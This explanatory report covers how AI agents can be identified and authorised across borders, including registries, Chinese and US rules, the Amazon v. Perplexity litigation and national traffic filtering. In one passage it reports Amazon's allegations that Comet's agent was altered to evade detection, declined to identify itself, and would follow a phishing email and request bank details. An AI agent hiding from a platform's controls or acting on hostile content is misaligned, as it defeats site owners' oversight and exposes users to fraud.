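Ordinary credentials rarely cover the powers legally delegated to an agent. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, give the example of a bank's payments agent that takes an instruction from a corporate customer's treasury agent. Each agent has a credential that lets it connect to the other's systems. The limits on what the customer's agent may order, and the credit agreement between the two companies, are in documents and separate systems that neither agent can read while it works. If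 the payment is wrong, the credential shows that the customer's agent could send the instruction, but not that the customer had authorised it.

An agent may also hand part of its task to another agent. Blycha and colleagues propose a rule that a delegated credential can only narrow the powers of the credential it comes from. A booking agent that may spend 40,000 yen could let a helper search for rooms, or spend up to 10,000 yen, but could not let it spend 50,000. The helper's acts would still be traceable to the company behind the booking agent after the helper had ceased to exist.

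It isn't obvious how many records a group of agents needs. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on law and AI agents, asks whether an agent that starts seventeen copies of itself is one agent or seventeen. It favors an answer based on the agents' goals, so that the law can reward and punish the agents themselves. The hotel needs only one record, because its claim is against the company and seventeen records would lead to the same company. Separate records are useful when one copy malfunctions and the operator wants to revoke that copy's powers without stopping the other sixteen.

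### Who would issue the record, and how a site abroad would check it

An operator can publish its own record, but then the hotel has to trust the operator. A company that sells identity checks or a public registry could issue the record instead. Blycha and colleagues favour registries. Their design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), gives each country a "home registry" for the agents of people and companies domiciled there. The registries would share a record format, much as an international standard lets a border officer read a passport from any country.

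For the hotel booking, AULA would work roughly as follows.

1. The American operator registers its agent in the United States. The registry ties the record to the company and to a code computed from the agent's software, so that a different program cannot use the same record.
2. The agent receives a signed credential that sets out its powers.
3. Before the agent acts, a separate program called a legal interlock compares the act with those powers. It can allow the act, deny it, pass it to a human or forward it for a decision elsewhere.
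4. The agent presents its credential to the hotel's booking software, which checks it against the American registry's public record or a saved copy.
5. If both sides use AULA, each signs a statement of which rules it applied. Software compares the statements afterwards and records any mismatch.

The public record is "name-blind". It confirms that an identified person or company is behind the agent but omits the name, which is held in a fuller record elsewhere. The hotel would presumably have to request the name under a contract or through a court.

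Sites can check AULA's credentials using a saved copy, without a live connection to the registry, so an outage in the United States would not stop bookings in Japan. But a hotel relying on a saved copy may accept an agent whose powers have already been revoked. A site could require a live check for a large order and accept a saved copy for a single room.

No American registry exists for step 1, and AULA as a whole exists only as a design. Blycha and colleagues describe the part that deals with self-copying agents as conceptual and want to test it in simulations. They also invite governments to discuss building such systems with them in commercial confidence, so they have an interest in the idea's success.

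### China's system for sealing the name

China has gone further in practice. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a national identity system that was in internal testing in July, with a public launch planned for the third quarter. Its authors work for a company that helped build the system and for state bodies that take part in it, and the paper contains no data from actual use.

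A person first proves their identity, partly through a face scan, to a service run by China's Ministry of Public Security. The service sends a reference number, without the person's name, to the State Information Center, a public institution under the country's economic planning agency. The person then registers each agent's public key with the center, which issues a credential that certifies the agent is registered to a verified person. When the agent calls a service that requires accountability, it generates a new proof from this credential, and the service checks and stores the proof. For companies, an official register of organisations replaces the ministry.

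The ministry therefore knows the name and the center knows the agent, but neither knows both. To trace an agent, a legal authority has to get the reference number from the center and then take it to the ministry. He et al. call this split-knowledge binding.

The split protects people against businesses and thieves. A shop that the agent visits has no name to sell or leak, and a thief who breaks into one of the two agencies gets only half of the information needed to identify the person. The split gives much less protection against the state, which controls both halves. He and colleagues acknowledge that no technical control blocks an improper request, that the system does not notify the person traced, and that no outside body can currently combine the two agencies' logs to check whether officials are abusing the power. The center can also cut off all of one person's agents at once when an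 authorised government agency asks. The rules do not yet specify which agencies may ask or how the person could appeal.

The secrecy also makes it harder for victims to sue. A hotel that loses money to a registered agent cannot look up who is behind it and has to persuade an authority to start a trace.

Even a successful trace may end at the wrong person. Somebody can pay a stranger to pass the face scan. Since each person is scanned only once, the stranger can then register any number of agents. Other real-name systems have produced black markets of this kind, so He et al. expect one here too.

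Registration was voluntary when they wrote. In practice, the pressure to register will depend on how many Chinese services demand the credential.

### Which Chinese rules bind

On 8 May 2026, three Chinese agencies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued *Implementation Opinions* on AI agents. According to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the government is to "explore" agent registration platforms. These would manage digital identities, help people find agents, and record each agent's developer, deployment, protocols and compliance certificates. The Opinions also promote the Agent Interconnection Protocol (AIP), a Chinese protocol for communication between agents. They distinguish decisions that only users may make, those that need a user's authorisation, and those that an agent may make alone. An identity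 record could include these limits in its description of the agent's delegated powers.

None of this requires an operator to register. The Opinions contain no effective date and no penalties, and most of their items are instructions for officials to research, encourage or explore something. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), carried on the government's English-language website, calls them "implementation guidelines". One item includes plans for filing requirements, tests and product recalls in sensitive sectors, but "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards", so any enforceable duty would have to come from those.

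The claim that the Opinions became enforceable on 15 July is therefore wrong, and probably comes from confusing them with another measure. Jiang (2026) reported in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* that interim rules on AI services providing sustained, human-like emotional interaction started on that date. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that these rules exclude work assistants and customer service, so an ordinary booking agent would fall outside them.

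A binding requirement is more likely to come from technical standards. On 26 June, China's standards authority announced seven documents on connecting agents, including one on an identity code and one on identity management. They are guidance for now, but the authority plans to make the identity code mandatory after trials, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), a briefing for European companies. SESEC warns that every agent operating in China may then need an identifier that follows the Chinese standard. Whether that would include a foreign agent that only visits a Chinese website would depend on how the final rule defines operating in China.

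On 17 July, at a conference in Shanghai, the Cyberspace Administration of China and other organisations proposed an initiative whose name CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* translates as *Global Cooperation Initiative on Mutual Trust, Interconnection and Interoperability of Intelligent Agents*. They call on countries to invest in research on agent identifiers and to write open, non-discriminatory and mutually compatible international standards, according to the Chinese text in Yicai's *《智能体互信互联互操作全球合作倡议》发布* (2026).

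The initiative creates no obligations, and its "mutual recognition" is mostly about technology. Two countries that recognise each other's standards can read each other's agent records but may still refuse to accept them as true. It also calls for countries to respect one another's data protection rules and models of government, so each can decide whose identity checks to trust.

### American standards and cloud customers

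The United States has no federal law on AI identity, according to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards and rules. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which mostly writes voluntary standards, has two relevant projects. Its cybersecurity centre has published a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of software and AI agents, an early step well before a standard. Kurtz and Krawiecka take this as a sign that authoritative American standards are coming. In February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers industry standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security and identity. NIST standards could specify how an operator should write a record that others can check, but NIST cannot require anyone to keep one.

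Some guidance uses "registry" differently, to mean an organisation's internal list of trusted agents. *AI Identity* describes advice from Singapore's cybersecurity agency that organisations should keep such a registry and give their agents short-lived credentials. This helps a company know which agents on its own systems are legitimate, but an outside business, such as a hotel abroad, could not consult the registry.

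Customer checks, also known as "know your customer" or KYC, start from the machine. Banks already have to verify who opens an account. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed similar rules for American companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and for foreign companies that resell it. They would have had to find out whether each customer was foreign. For foreign customers, they would have had to:

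- collect the name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to reach the account;
- verify the customer's identity and that of the account's real owners;
- keep the records and certify to the department each year that the checks were working;
- report any customer training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

The department could also have restricted or banned accounts for particular foreign customers or countries.

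The proposal was still unfinished in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the report on AI training. The identity checks kept their legal basis because they rest on a separate order he had signed in January 2021, but a proposed rule does not require cloud hosts to check anyone. The main later bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend export controls to foreigners who use restricted chips through the cloud, but it would not produce a general record of who runs agents. The House of Representatives passed an earlier version in 2024, but the Senate did not. The House passed the current bill in January 2026, and it will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

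If the 2024 rules had taken effect, they would have helped identify the operators of some agents but not others. An American host would have had the verified name of any foreign operator that rented its servers. American investigators could have asked the host for that name, but a Japanese hotel would still have needed their help to get it. The rules would not have covered an Irish host unless it was reselling an American company's service. They would not have helped the investigation of the German wiki, because OpenAI was an American customer and Microsoft presumably knew it well.

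### An honest company, a stolen credential and a model at home

A five-person travel company in Brazil might want its agent to book rooms abroad and be happy to give its name. If Brazil had a registry that Japan trusted, a Japanese hotel could check the agent quickly, and a complaint about a duplicate booking would reach someone who could fix it. China's system would be harder to enter because it verifies individuals through a Chinese ministry and companies through a Chinese register, which doesn't include companies registered only in Brazil. The company might have to set up a subsidiary or find a local partner. For American sites, it would have no official registry to join. A cloud provider's customer check would require little more than some paperwork when the company rented a server.

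Now suppose a thief copies the Brazilian company's private key and credential. Every check still succeeds and points to the company. The registry makes the mistake more convincing, because the hotel now has an official record that names an innocent company. Kurtz and Krawiecka report that state-backed hacking groups such as Silk Typhoon and Salt Typhoon have already used poorly managed machine credentials to spy on critical infrastructure. Some researchers argue that nobody can frame a registered person for an act that the person's agent never signed, but they assume that nobody has stolen the key.

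Revocation stops a thief only after somebody notices the theft, and it takes effect even later at sites that rely on saved copies. Until then, the record's limits on what the agent may do matter more, because a thief who can book only one cheap room per customer can do much less harm than one who can also move money.

In the third case, someone downloads an open-weight model and runs an agent on a home computer. The developer cannot withdraw the model, and no cloud host is involved that could run a customer check. If the person does not register the agent, there is no registry record to revoke. Blycha and colleagues accept that such a copy "is governed only at the boundaries where governed counterparties refuse it". A hotel can refuse it on a booking channel built only for agents, but to refuse it on the ordinary website, where the agent may pass for a guest, the hotel would have to demand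 credentials from people too.

Registries and customer checks are best at identifying parties that are willing to be found or that need a commercial cloud. They will rarely identify a careful attacker, but they are still useful because many disputes will involve honest companies whose agents went wrong.

### Mutual recognition, privacy and small operators

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's identity check in place of its own. He et al. write that no such arrangement exists for agent identities. They compare a Chinese agent identity in Europe to a Chinese national identity card, which isn't valid as a travel document.

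A country that recognises a foreign record accepts that someone has checked the operator, but it also needs to know whether the other country would reveal the operator's name when something goes wrong. Suppose Japan accepted Chinese credentials but China refused to trace an agent for a Japanese court. The hotel would know that a verified person had caused its losses but have no way to reach them. A request in the other direction is more worrying for the operator, because a government might ask Japan to name a critic whose agent had been collecting public documents about it. He et al. argue that a country with a strong rule of law must not honour tracing requests from a country without one unless the request meets its own standard of due process. They predict that trade between agents will split between these two groups of countries.

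Recognition also makes each registry partly dependent on the weakest one. If 30 countries accepted one another's records, a fraudster would register wherever the check was easiest. A workable agreement would need inspections and a way to suspend a careless registry. Suspension would also leave the honest operators registered there without records that other countries accept.

Privacy depends mainly on who can open the record. A public name would suit the hotel best, but it would expose price-checkers such as Consumer Reports. Sealed records like China's hide the name from shops but let the state see it. He et al. concede that a third arrangement resists abuse better. It mathematically splits the ability to reveal a name among several parties, so that enough of them must cooperate to do so. They doubt that these parties would be independent, because in practice the state would appoint them.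 An international system could place the parties in different countries so that no government could reveal a name alone, but a few governments could then block a legitimate trace.

Even when the name of the party behind an agent is hidden, the agent's activity can reveal it. In the Chinese system, an agent keeps the same public identifier at every service it visits, so the services could pool their records of what it did. If the agent books one family's medical appointments, those records would soon show whose agent it is.

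Separate national registries would burden small operators most. Meta could easily afford to register in ten countries. The Brazilian travel company might face ten sets of fees, forms and local representatives, and would probably give up on most of those markets. Mutual recognition would reduce that to one registration. A student who runs an agent as a hobby might not manage even one, particularly if only companies could register.

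The burden would be much lighter if sites asked for a registry record only when they needed to know who operates an agent. A hotel can let an unknown agent look at prices, or book a single room with payment in advance, because it loses little if the agent disappears. It has more reason to require a registered operator before holding 50 rooms on credit. Countries could start by recognizing each other's registries for transactions like this, where both companies expect to sign a contract anyway and give up little privacy by being named.

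## When a platform may refuse an agent

A registry could tell the hotel in Japan who operates the booking agent. The hotel would still have to decide whether to let the agent in, and might want to know whether the law would back a refusal. Both questions concern authorisation, which is permission to use a computer system or an account. An agent that works in a user's account may need permission from both the user and the platform, which here means a destination site where people hold accounts or do business. The user usually grants permission by giving the agent an instruction and a logged-in browser. The platform permits or forbids agents through its rules.

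A successful login shows very little about either permission, because the right password works whether the customer, an agent or a thief enters it.

### Requests, contracts and technical barriers

| Means | What it is | What happens to an agent that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Request | Nothing, unless the site also blocks it |
| Terms of service | Contract | The user may lose the account; the platform may sue |
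| Login | Technical barrier, usually with a contract attached | It cannot reach the account without credentials |
| Rate limit | Technical barrier | Further requests fail or slow down |
| Charge per request | Offer of a contract, backed by a barrier | It gets no page until it pays |
| Block on a country or network | Technical barrier | It gets an error, unless it uses a relay elsewhere |
| Default setting at a content delivery network | Technical barrier that the site may never have chosen | The same as for any other block |

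A robots.txt file is a plain-text list of the pages that a site's owner would like particular bots to leave alone. Two lines are enough to ask one of OpenAI's bots to stay away from a whole site:

```
User-agent: ChatGPT-User
Disallow: /
```

In November 2025, Amazon added a rule against ChatGPT-User, the OpenAI bot that fetches pages to answer a user's question. This went further than Amazon's existing rule against OpenAI's training crawler (Modern Retail, 2025). *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (Modern Retail, 2025) reports that Amazon's rules also cover bots from China's Huawei and France's Mistral.

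The file does not actually block bots, despite such headlines. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that the rules are not legally binding and that bots can ignore them. An agent using an ordinary browser may never read them, because browsers don't normally fetch the file.

Terms of service can bind the people who accept them, usually when they open an account. An AI agent cannot be a party to a contract, and its operator may never have accepted the terms. Requiring a login keeps out anyone without credentials and can also strengthen the platform's legal position, because American courts distinguish password-protected pages from pages that anyone can open.

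A site can charge per request by answering with the web's "Payment Required" code and sending the page once the agent has paid. At a tenth of a cent per request, an agent that opened a dozen hotel pages would owe about a cent. The 200,000 requests to the US Department of Education would have cost the operator $200, which might have led someone there to check the bill.

Default settings matter because many site owners never change them. In July 2025 Cloudflare made blocking AI crawlers the default for new customers. A similar default for agents could lead a hotel to turn away guests who book through them, without anyone at the hotel having decided to.

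### Does the user's permission cover the agent?

The case for admitting agents is short:

1. A customer may use their own account.
2. A customer may have someone or something else do it for them.
3. So the customer's agent may use the account.

Platforms object that a customer may use an account only on the conditions attached to it. When Amazon blocked Meta's Muse in September 2026, customers who had sent Muse to shop there saw a popup that began, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Amazon added in the popup that customers had agreed to those conditions (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

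The reply is that a customer who breaks a shop's conditions has breached a contract but has not hacked a computer. The US Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which concerned a police officer who searched a database he was allowed to use, but for an improper purpose. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that people exceed their authorised access if they take information from off-limits parts of a computer, but not if they misuse information they are permitted to see.

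The right to delegate is more doubtful. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's social media accounts in one place, using passwords they had willingly shared. It continued after Facebook told it to stop. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that a platform can revoke a third party's access even when users have shared their credentials, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The court compared this to a bank turning away someone who arrives with a shotgun, even though a friend has lent him the key to a safe-deposit box there.

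Defenders of agents answer that the customer has not given anyone else access. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that users operate a tool like Comet, not the company behind it (EFF). This argument is convincing for a program that fills in an address, but less so for an agent when the company's servers determine every click, even though the customer still sets the task.

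Even if the customer may delegate, the platform can object that an agent adds risks. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords, which go into secure storage. Perplexity, the American company that makes Comet, says its users' credentials stay on their own devices (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025).

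The customer is entitled to take some of these risks. But a hijacked agent could also harm others. The platform would have to deal with the fraudulent orders, and other customers would wait longer for their complaints to be handled.

According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*, Perplexity holds that an agent inherits its user's permissions. The short argument depends on this assumption, but it does not follow from a right to delegate. For example, a hotel guest may send a friend to collect a suitcase, but this does not entitle the friend to use the pool.

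The argument shows at most that the agent does nothing wrong by entering, not that the platform must serve the agent or even keep the customer's account open.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity began before Comet existed. According to Amazon's complaint, in November 2024 Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" tool was placing orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed (Retail Insight Network). The short argument would not help Perplexity in that case, because the accounts did not belong to the customers.

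Perplexity's Comet works in the customer's account. Amazon says that it detected Comet in its store in August 2025, and that Perplexity then released new versions to avoid detection. In a cease-and-desist letter on 31 October, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity had refused repeated requests to make Comet identify itself. It also cited a report that Comet would open an obvious phishing email, visit the malicious site and ask its user for bank details. Amazon sued Perplexity in November.

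It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian statute. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) sets out what a company has to prove under the CFAA:

- the defendant intentionally accessed a computer;
- it had no authorisation, or exceeded what it had;
- it obtained information by doing so;
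- the computer was a "protected" one, which covers practically any machine on the internet;
- the losses came to at least $5,000 within a year.

The appeal depended on who had accessed Amazon's computers. When a customer gives Comet's agent a shopping task, the agent takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers return instructions, and the browser on the customer's computer carries them out. Amazon's servers therefore exchange data only with the customer's computer. Amazon argued that the agent still sends and receives the data, and that the agent exists on Perplexity's system (MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025)).

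| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Federal district court, California | Temporarily barred Comet's assistant from Amazon, because Amazon had not authorised it, whatever its customers had permitted |
| By 17 March | Ninth Circuit | Paused that order during the appeal |
| 4 August | Ninth Circuit | Cancelled the order, because the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon |
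| 10 September | Ninth Circuit | Left the August ruling in place |

The judges did not find the question easy. At a hearing before the August ruling, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to a report carried by Stockopedia.

The panel then rejected that analogy. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court read this to mean a person. It called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers criminals for using an AI browser.

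If the assistant is a tool, it could be the customer's or Perplexity's, since both are persons under the statute and both contributed to what it did. The court decided between them by the route the requests took. It distinguished *Power Ventures* because that company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook's platform, whereas Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. According to Cooley, the outcome might differ in a case where the AI company had more control over its agent or its servers contacted the website directly.

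The booking agent may well be such a case. Its operator rents the browser in Ireland that sends its requests, and so has a weaker claim than Perplexity that only the user accessed the hotel's system. The ruling therefore gives developers a legal reason to run agents on users' own computers, where websites find it hardest to tell agents from people.

### What Amazon can still do

The court was ruling only on a temporary order, so it assessed Amazon's chances and did not reach a final judgment. It limited its ruling to anti-hacking law and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. According to Ropes & Gray, a platform in this position could still sue for breach of contract, unfair competition and trespass to chattels, which is interference with someone's belongings, such as a server.

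An earlier case suggests that these claims can succeed. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit rejected LinkedIn's hacking argument, holding that collecting data from public web pages is not access "without authorization". But hiQ had also broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly through fake profiles, and the case ended with a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent ban on hiQ's scraping.

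Amazon has moved in the same direction. On 18 August it asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court refused in September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. Amazon then returned to the district court and on 21 September filed an amended complaint, which Constantin describes as relying on contract law. In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If that undermines the finding about where the requests go, it could also revive the hacking claim. For now Perplexity may keep sending Comet to Amazon, and the contract claims are undecided.

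A contract claim against Perplexity is difficult because the shopper accepted Amazon's terms. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on the ruling alongside McCarthy, asks what happens to Perplexity's users if Perplexity is not responsible. Amazon could close their accounts or, in theory, sue them. Few shops want to sue their customers, so Amazon has good reason to look for something that Perplexity itself agreed to or did.

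Goldman sees a problem whether or not a website can create a legal barrier by adding a sentence to its terms. If it can, people risk liability by visiting sites whose terms they have not read. But Amazon had made its wishes clear, and it is hard to explain why the law should ignore them.

The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon's reading of the anti-hacking laws would discourage journalism and research. People who study platforms often use automated tools in accounts that volunteers have let them access, and these tools technically look much like a shopper's agent.

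### What the border adds

Perplexity, an American company, received a letter and appeared in court. To stop a foreign operator, a platform first has to determine which country's law applies, because a different country's law can reverse the outcome.

Japan's Act on Prohibition of Unauthorized Computer Access (1999) makes it an offence to use someone else's password to get past a login over a network, unless the site's administrator or the account holder consents. If a customer in Japan gives an agent a password, the agent can therefore use it lawfully under the Act, even if the shop has objected. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the platform's refusal outweighed the users' consent. In Japan, the account holder's consent does not cover entry through a security flaw, which requires the administrator's consent, and it does not stop the shop from closing the customer's account.

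Each kind of claim also has its own rules about which law governs. Anti-hacking laws generally cover computers in the country that passed them, and some, such as the CFAA, also cover computers abroad if their use affects that country's commerce. Terms of service usually name the law that governs them, but many countries let consumers keep the protection of their home law. For the hotel booking, a court might apply Japanese law to the intrusion, Brazilian consumer law to the guest's contract and American law to the operator's dealings with the company that rents out the browser.

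Winning in court may not help the hotel much. Suppose its 40 false bookings cost it 40,000 yen each, or 1.6 million yen in all, and a Japanese court ordered the American operator to pay. If the operator had nothing in Japan, the hotel would have to ask an American court to recognise the judgment. That court would check, among other things, whether the operator had proper notice and whether the Japanese court had jurisdiction over it. Lawyers and translators could easily cost the hotel more than the 1.6 million yen it was owed.

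An order to keep the agent away would be harder still to enforce, since American state laws on recognising foreign judgments mostly cover awards of money. The hotel could sue in the United States from the start, but it would then need to bring its claim under American law. None of this is possible if the hotel cannot name the operator.

Technical refusal avoids all of these problems. It costs little, takes effect at once in every country, and does not require the platform to know who the operator is. Amazon chose it even against Meta, a large American company that it could easily have sued. Amazon imposed the block on a Sunday evening, after Meta had declined to take Amazon out of Muse.

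A platform can block only the agents it recognises, which gives operators a reason to hide theirs. Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify Comet's assistant and block it. Meta began signing some of Muse's requests about three weeks after Amazon's block, and those signatures make Muse easier to refuse wherever it uses them. A platform that wants agents to identify themselves probably has to admit at least some that do.

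### Security or competition?

Amazon also competes with the agents it refuses. It has a shopping assistant called Rufus and an experimental agent called Buy for Me, which buys from other retailers from within Amazon's app. PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit* puts Amazon's advertising business at $68.6 billion. That business depends on people seeing ads while they browse, and an agent may show its user none of them. According to Atkins's *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (2026), Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wanted to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads.

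Amazon says that companies that buy on a customer's behalf should operate openly and respect a seller's decision not to take part. Its spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which take orders for restaurants, and to online travel agencies. The comparison is fair with respect to disclosure, since a restaurant normally knows which app sent the order. Amazon has also hinted that it may work with outside agents later. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* mentions a job advertisement for someone with experience of "agentic commerce".

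Some of Amazon's security complaints may well be justified, and a company can act for both honest and commercial reasons. The details still favour Perplexity's account of the motive. Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse rather than fix the faults it had listed. It also made the commercial objection that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages.

The Ninth Circuit found Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing on the evidence it had. It said the ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026)).

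TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. Blocking them all would fit a security policy that treats every outsider alike as well as it would fit a plan to keep out every serious rival. A better test of Amazon's motive would be whether it would admit an agent that identified itself, stored no passwords and kept to a rate limit, and whether its own agents, Rufus and Buy for Me, meet the same conditions.

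Even a bad motive might not make the refusal unlawful. American competition law rarely requires a company, even a dominant one, to deal with a rival. The court cited consumer choice when it declined to help Amazon block Comet, but its remarks do not require Amazon to give Comet access.

The competition objection is much weaker against the hotel in Japan. A guest whose agent is refused can book at another hotel, and the hotel has no agent of its own to protect. A reasonable rule could let small sites refuse any agent but require dominant platforms to publish their conditions and apply them to their own agents too. A competition authority would have to check compliance, because rivals cannot see how Amazon's own agents handle customers' passwords.

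## Blocking and disconnecting at the national network boundary

When Amazon blocks Muse, the block covers only Amazon. A government could try to keep an agent away from every site in the country by ordering network operators to filter traffic. Many governments already use the necessary equipment for censorship. But a censor mostly wants to stop residents from reaching certain foreign websites, so it filters connections by destination. A foreign agent that books a room connects to a domestic website, which the government does not want to block.

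### Five ways to filter traffic

*A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques* (Hall, Aaron and colleagues, 2023) describes how censors recognise and interrupt traffic. The table applies five of these methods to agents that visit domestic sites from abroad, and to residents who use an agent service based abroad.

| What the filter goes by | Foreign agents visiting domestic sites | Residents using a foreign agent service | What else it stops |
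|---|---|---|---|
| Address or network | Stops those that arrive directly from a listed network | Stops them until they use a relay or the service moves | Everything else at the same addresses |
| Domain name | Stops none, unless the site vanishes for everyone abroad | Stops them until they change DNS server | Anything else under that name |
| Server name in the opening message | Stops none, because every visitor sends the same name | Stops them unless the name is encrypted | Anything else under that name |
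| Deep packet inspection | Stops some, with many errors | Stops some, rather more easily | Ordinary traffic that looks similar |
| Allowlist of foreign networks | Stops all except those on listed networks or domestic relays | Stops all unlisted services | Most of the foreign internet |

The simplest method is address blocking, in which a router discards every packet to or from a listed address, regardless of the packet's contents. Hall and colleagues put the limit at a few thousand individual addresses, because routers have little space for blocklist entries. One entry can cover a whole block of addresses, but rented home connections are scattered among the blocks of ordinary internet providers.

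Japan could not stop the hotel booking this way, because only the content delivery network's address appears at the Japanese boundary. Japan would have to block the content delivery network itself, which would cut foreign visitors off from every website in Japan that relies on it.

To filter by domain name, a state makes DNS servers give a false answer or none, or has equipment on the network inject a forged answer before the real one arrives. Turkey used this method to block Twitter and YouTube for almost a week in March 2014. The block was so easy to avoid that Twitter became more popular, until Turkish providers blocked its IP addresses too. Filtering by domain name does not work against the booking agent, which looks up the hotel's name from Ireland through a DNS server that Japan does not control. Japan could order the servers for .jp names to ignore queries from abroad, but that would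 also stop foreign guests from finding the hotel.

Filtering by server name uses the domain name that browsers normally send unencrypted, so a censor can block one site without blocking others at the same IP address. But the booking agent sends the same hotel domain name as every other visitor, so this filter can't single it out. Newer encryption can hide the name, which leaves a censor to either let the connection through or block everything that uses that encryption. In 2020 China blocked every connection that used an early version of it, including harmless ones.

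Deep packet inspection examines the contents and patterns of traffic as well as the addresses. The equipment usually works on a copy to avoid slowing the original traffic. When it finds a match, it can send forged "reset" packets that signal to each end that the other has closed the connection. This fails with QUIC, a newer way of carrying web traffic, so the censor has to drop the packets instead. With encrypted traffic, the equipment has to identify agents from clues such as packet sizes and timing, and because harmful agents are rare, most of its alarms for them would be false. An attack like the one on Library and Archives Canada, which took 13 requests, could also be over before the equipment had seen enough traffic to recognise it.

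A government could force a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the identity of websites, to issue false certificates. The government's equipment could then pose as the hotel, decrypt the request and check the agent's signature. It could also read any passwords or medical records that crossed the boundary. Browser makers would probably stop accepting the authority's certificates once they noticed.

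An allowlist blocks everything except what is on it. In 2020 Iran allowed only three protocols (DNS, TLS and HTTP) on certain channels and cut any connection on them that it could not identify. Agents also use those protocols, so such a list would stop hardly any of them. A list of approved foreign networks would stop far more, including agents that come through foreign home connections, but it would also block foreign guests who book by hand from unlisted networks. A modern economy can hardly do without Amazon's and Google's clouds, and a list that included them would admit many of the agents it was meant to stop.

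Equipment at the boundary also misses requests that start inside the country, such as those sent through a rented home connection. Overall, a national filter is much better at stopping residents from using a foreign agent service than at stopping foreign agents from visiting the country's websites.

### When a block hits the wrong target

The closest precedent for a national campaign against agents is Russia's attempt to block the messaging app Telegram. In April 2018, Telegram was moving between addresses in Amazon's and Google's clouds to stay online, and the regulator, Roskomnadzor, responded by blocking more than 15 million of the two companies' addresses. This took down unrelated shops, games and business services. Telegram largely kept working, and Russia lifted the ban in June 2020.

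An agent's operator can change addresses at least as easily as Telegram did. Many bots run on the same two clouds that Telegram used, so a state that tried to block agents by address would soon be blocking those clouds' addresses again. It would also face many operators rather than one company, and most of them would not be trying to evade the block.

A block can do a lot of damage even when its target stays still. China once dropped all traffic to GitHub, a site where programmers around the world store and share code, for three days because of a single project there. Hall and colleagues also describe two mistakes that spread much further than the censor intended:

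- In 2008 Pakistan Telecom blocked YouTube by announcing false routes to it. The announcement leaked abroad, and networks around the world sent their YouTube traffic to Pakistan for many hours.
- In January 2014 China misconfigured its DNS filter, which then directed all the requests passing through it to a single domain. Hall and colleagues report that this is thought to be the largest internet service outage in history.

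A state that added agents to its filters would have to change the lists constantly as operators moved, and each change could introduce another mistake like these.

### Filtering in China and Russia

China and Russia each combine several blocking methods. *CensorLess* (2026), a paper on evading censorship, names both among the governments that block websites. It lists address blocking, DNS injection, filtering by server name, interference with QUIC and throttling among censors' techniques, and adds that some local governments now run their own filters. China and Russia also analyse traffic to find and block the proxies that people use to evade the filters.

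China is the only country known to use active probing. When its firewall flags a foreign server as a possible proxy, Chinese equipment connects to that server and tries to use it as one. If the server responds as a proxy would, the firewall blocks it. This has worked well against Tor, a network of relays that hides who is visiting a site. Probing would do little against agents, because an agent makes outgoing connections and doesn't need to accept the incoming ones that probing relies on.

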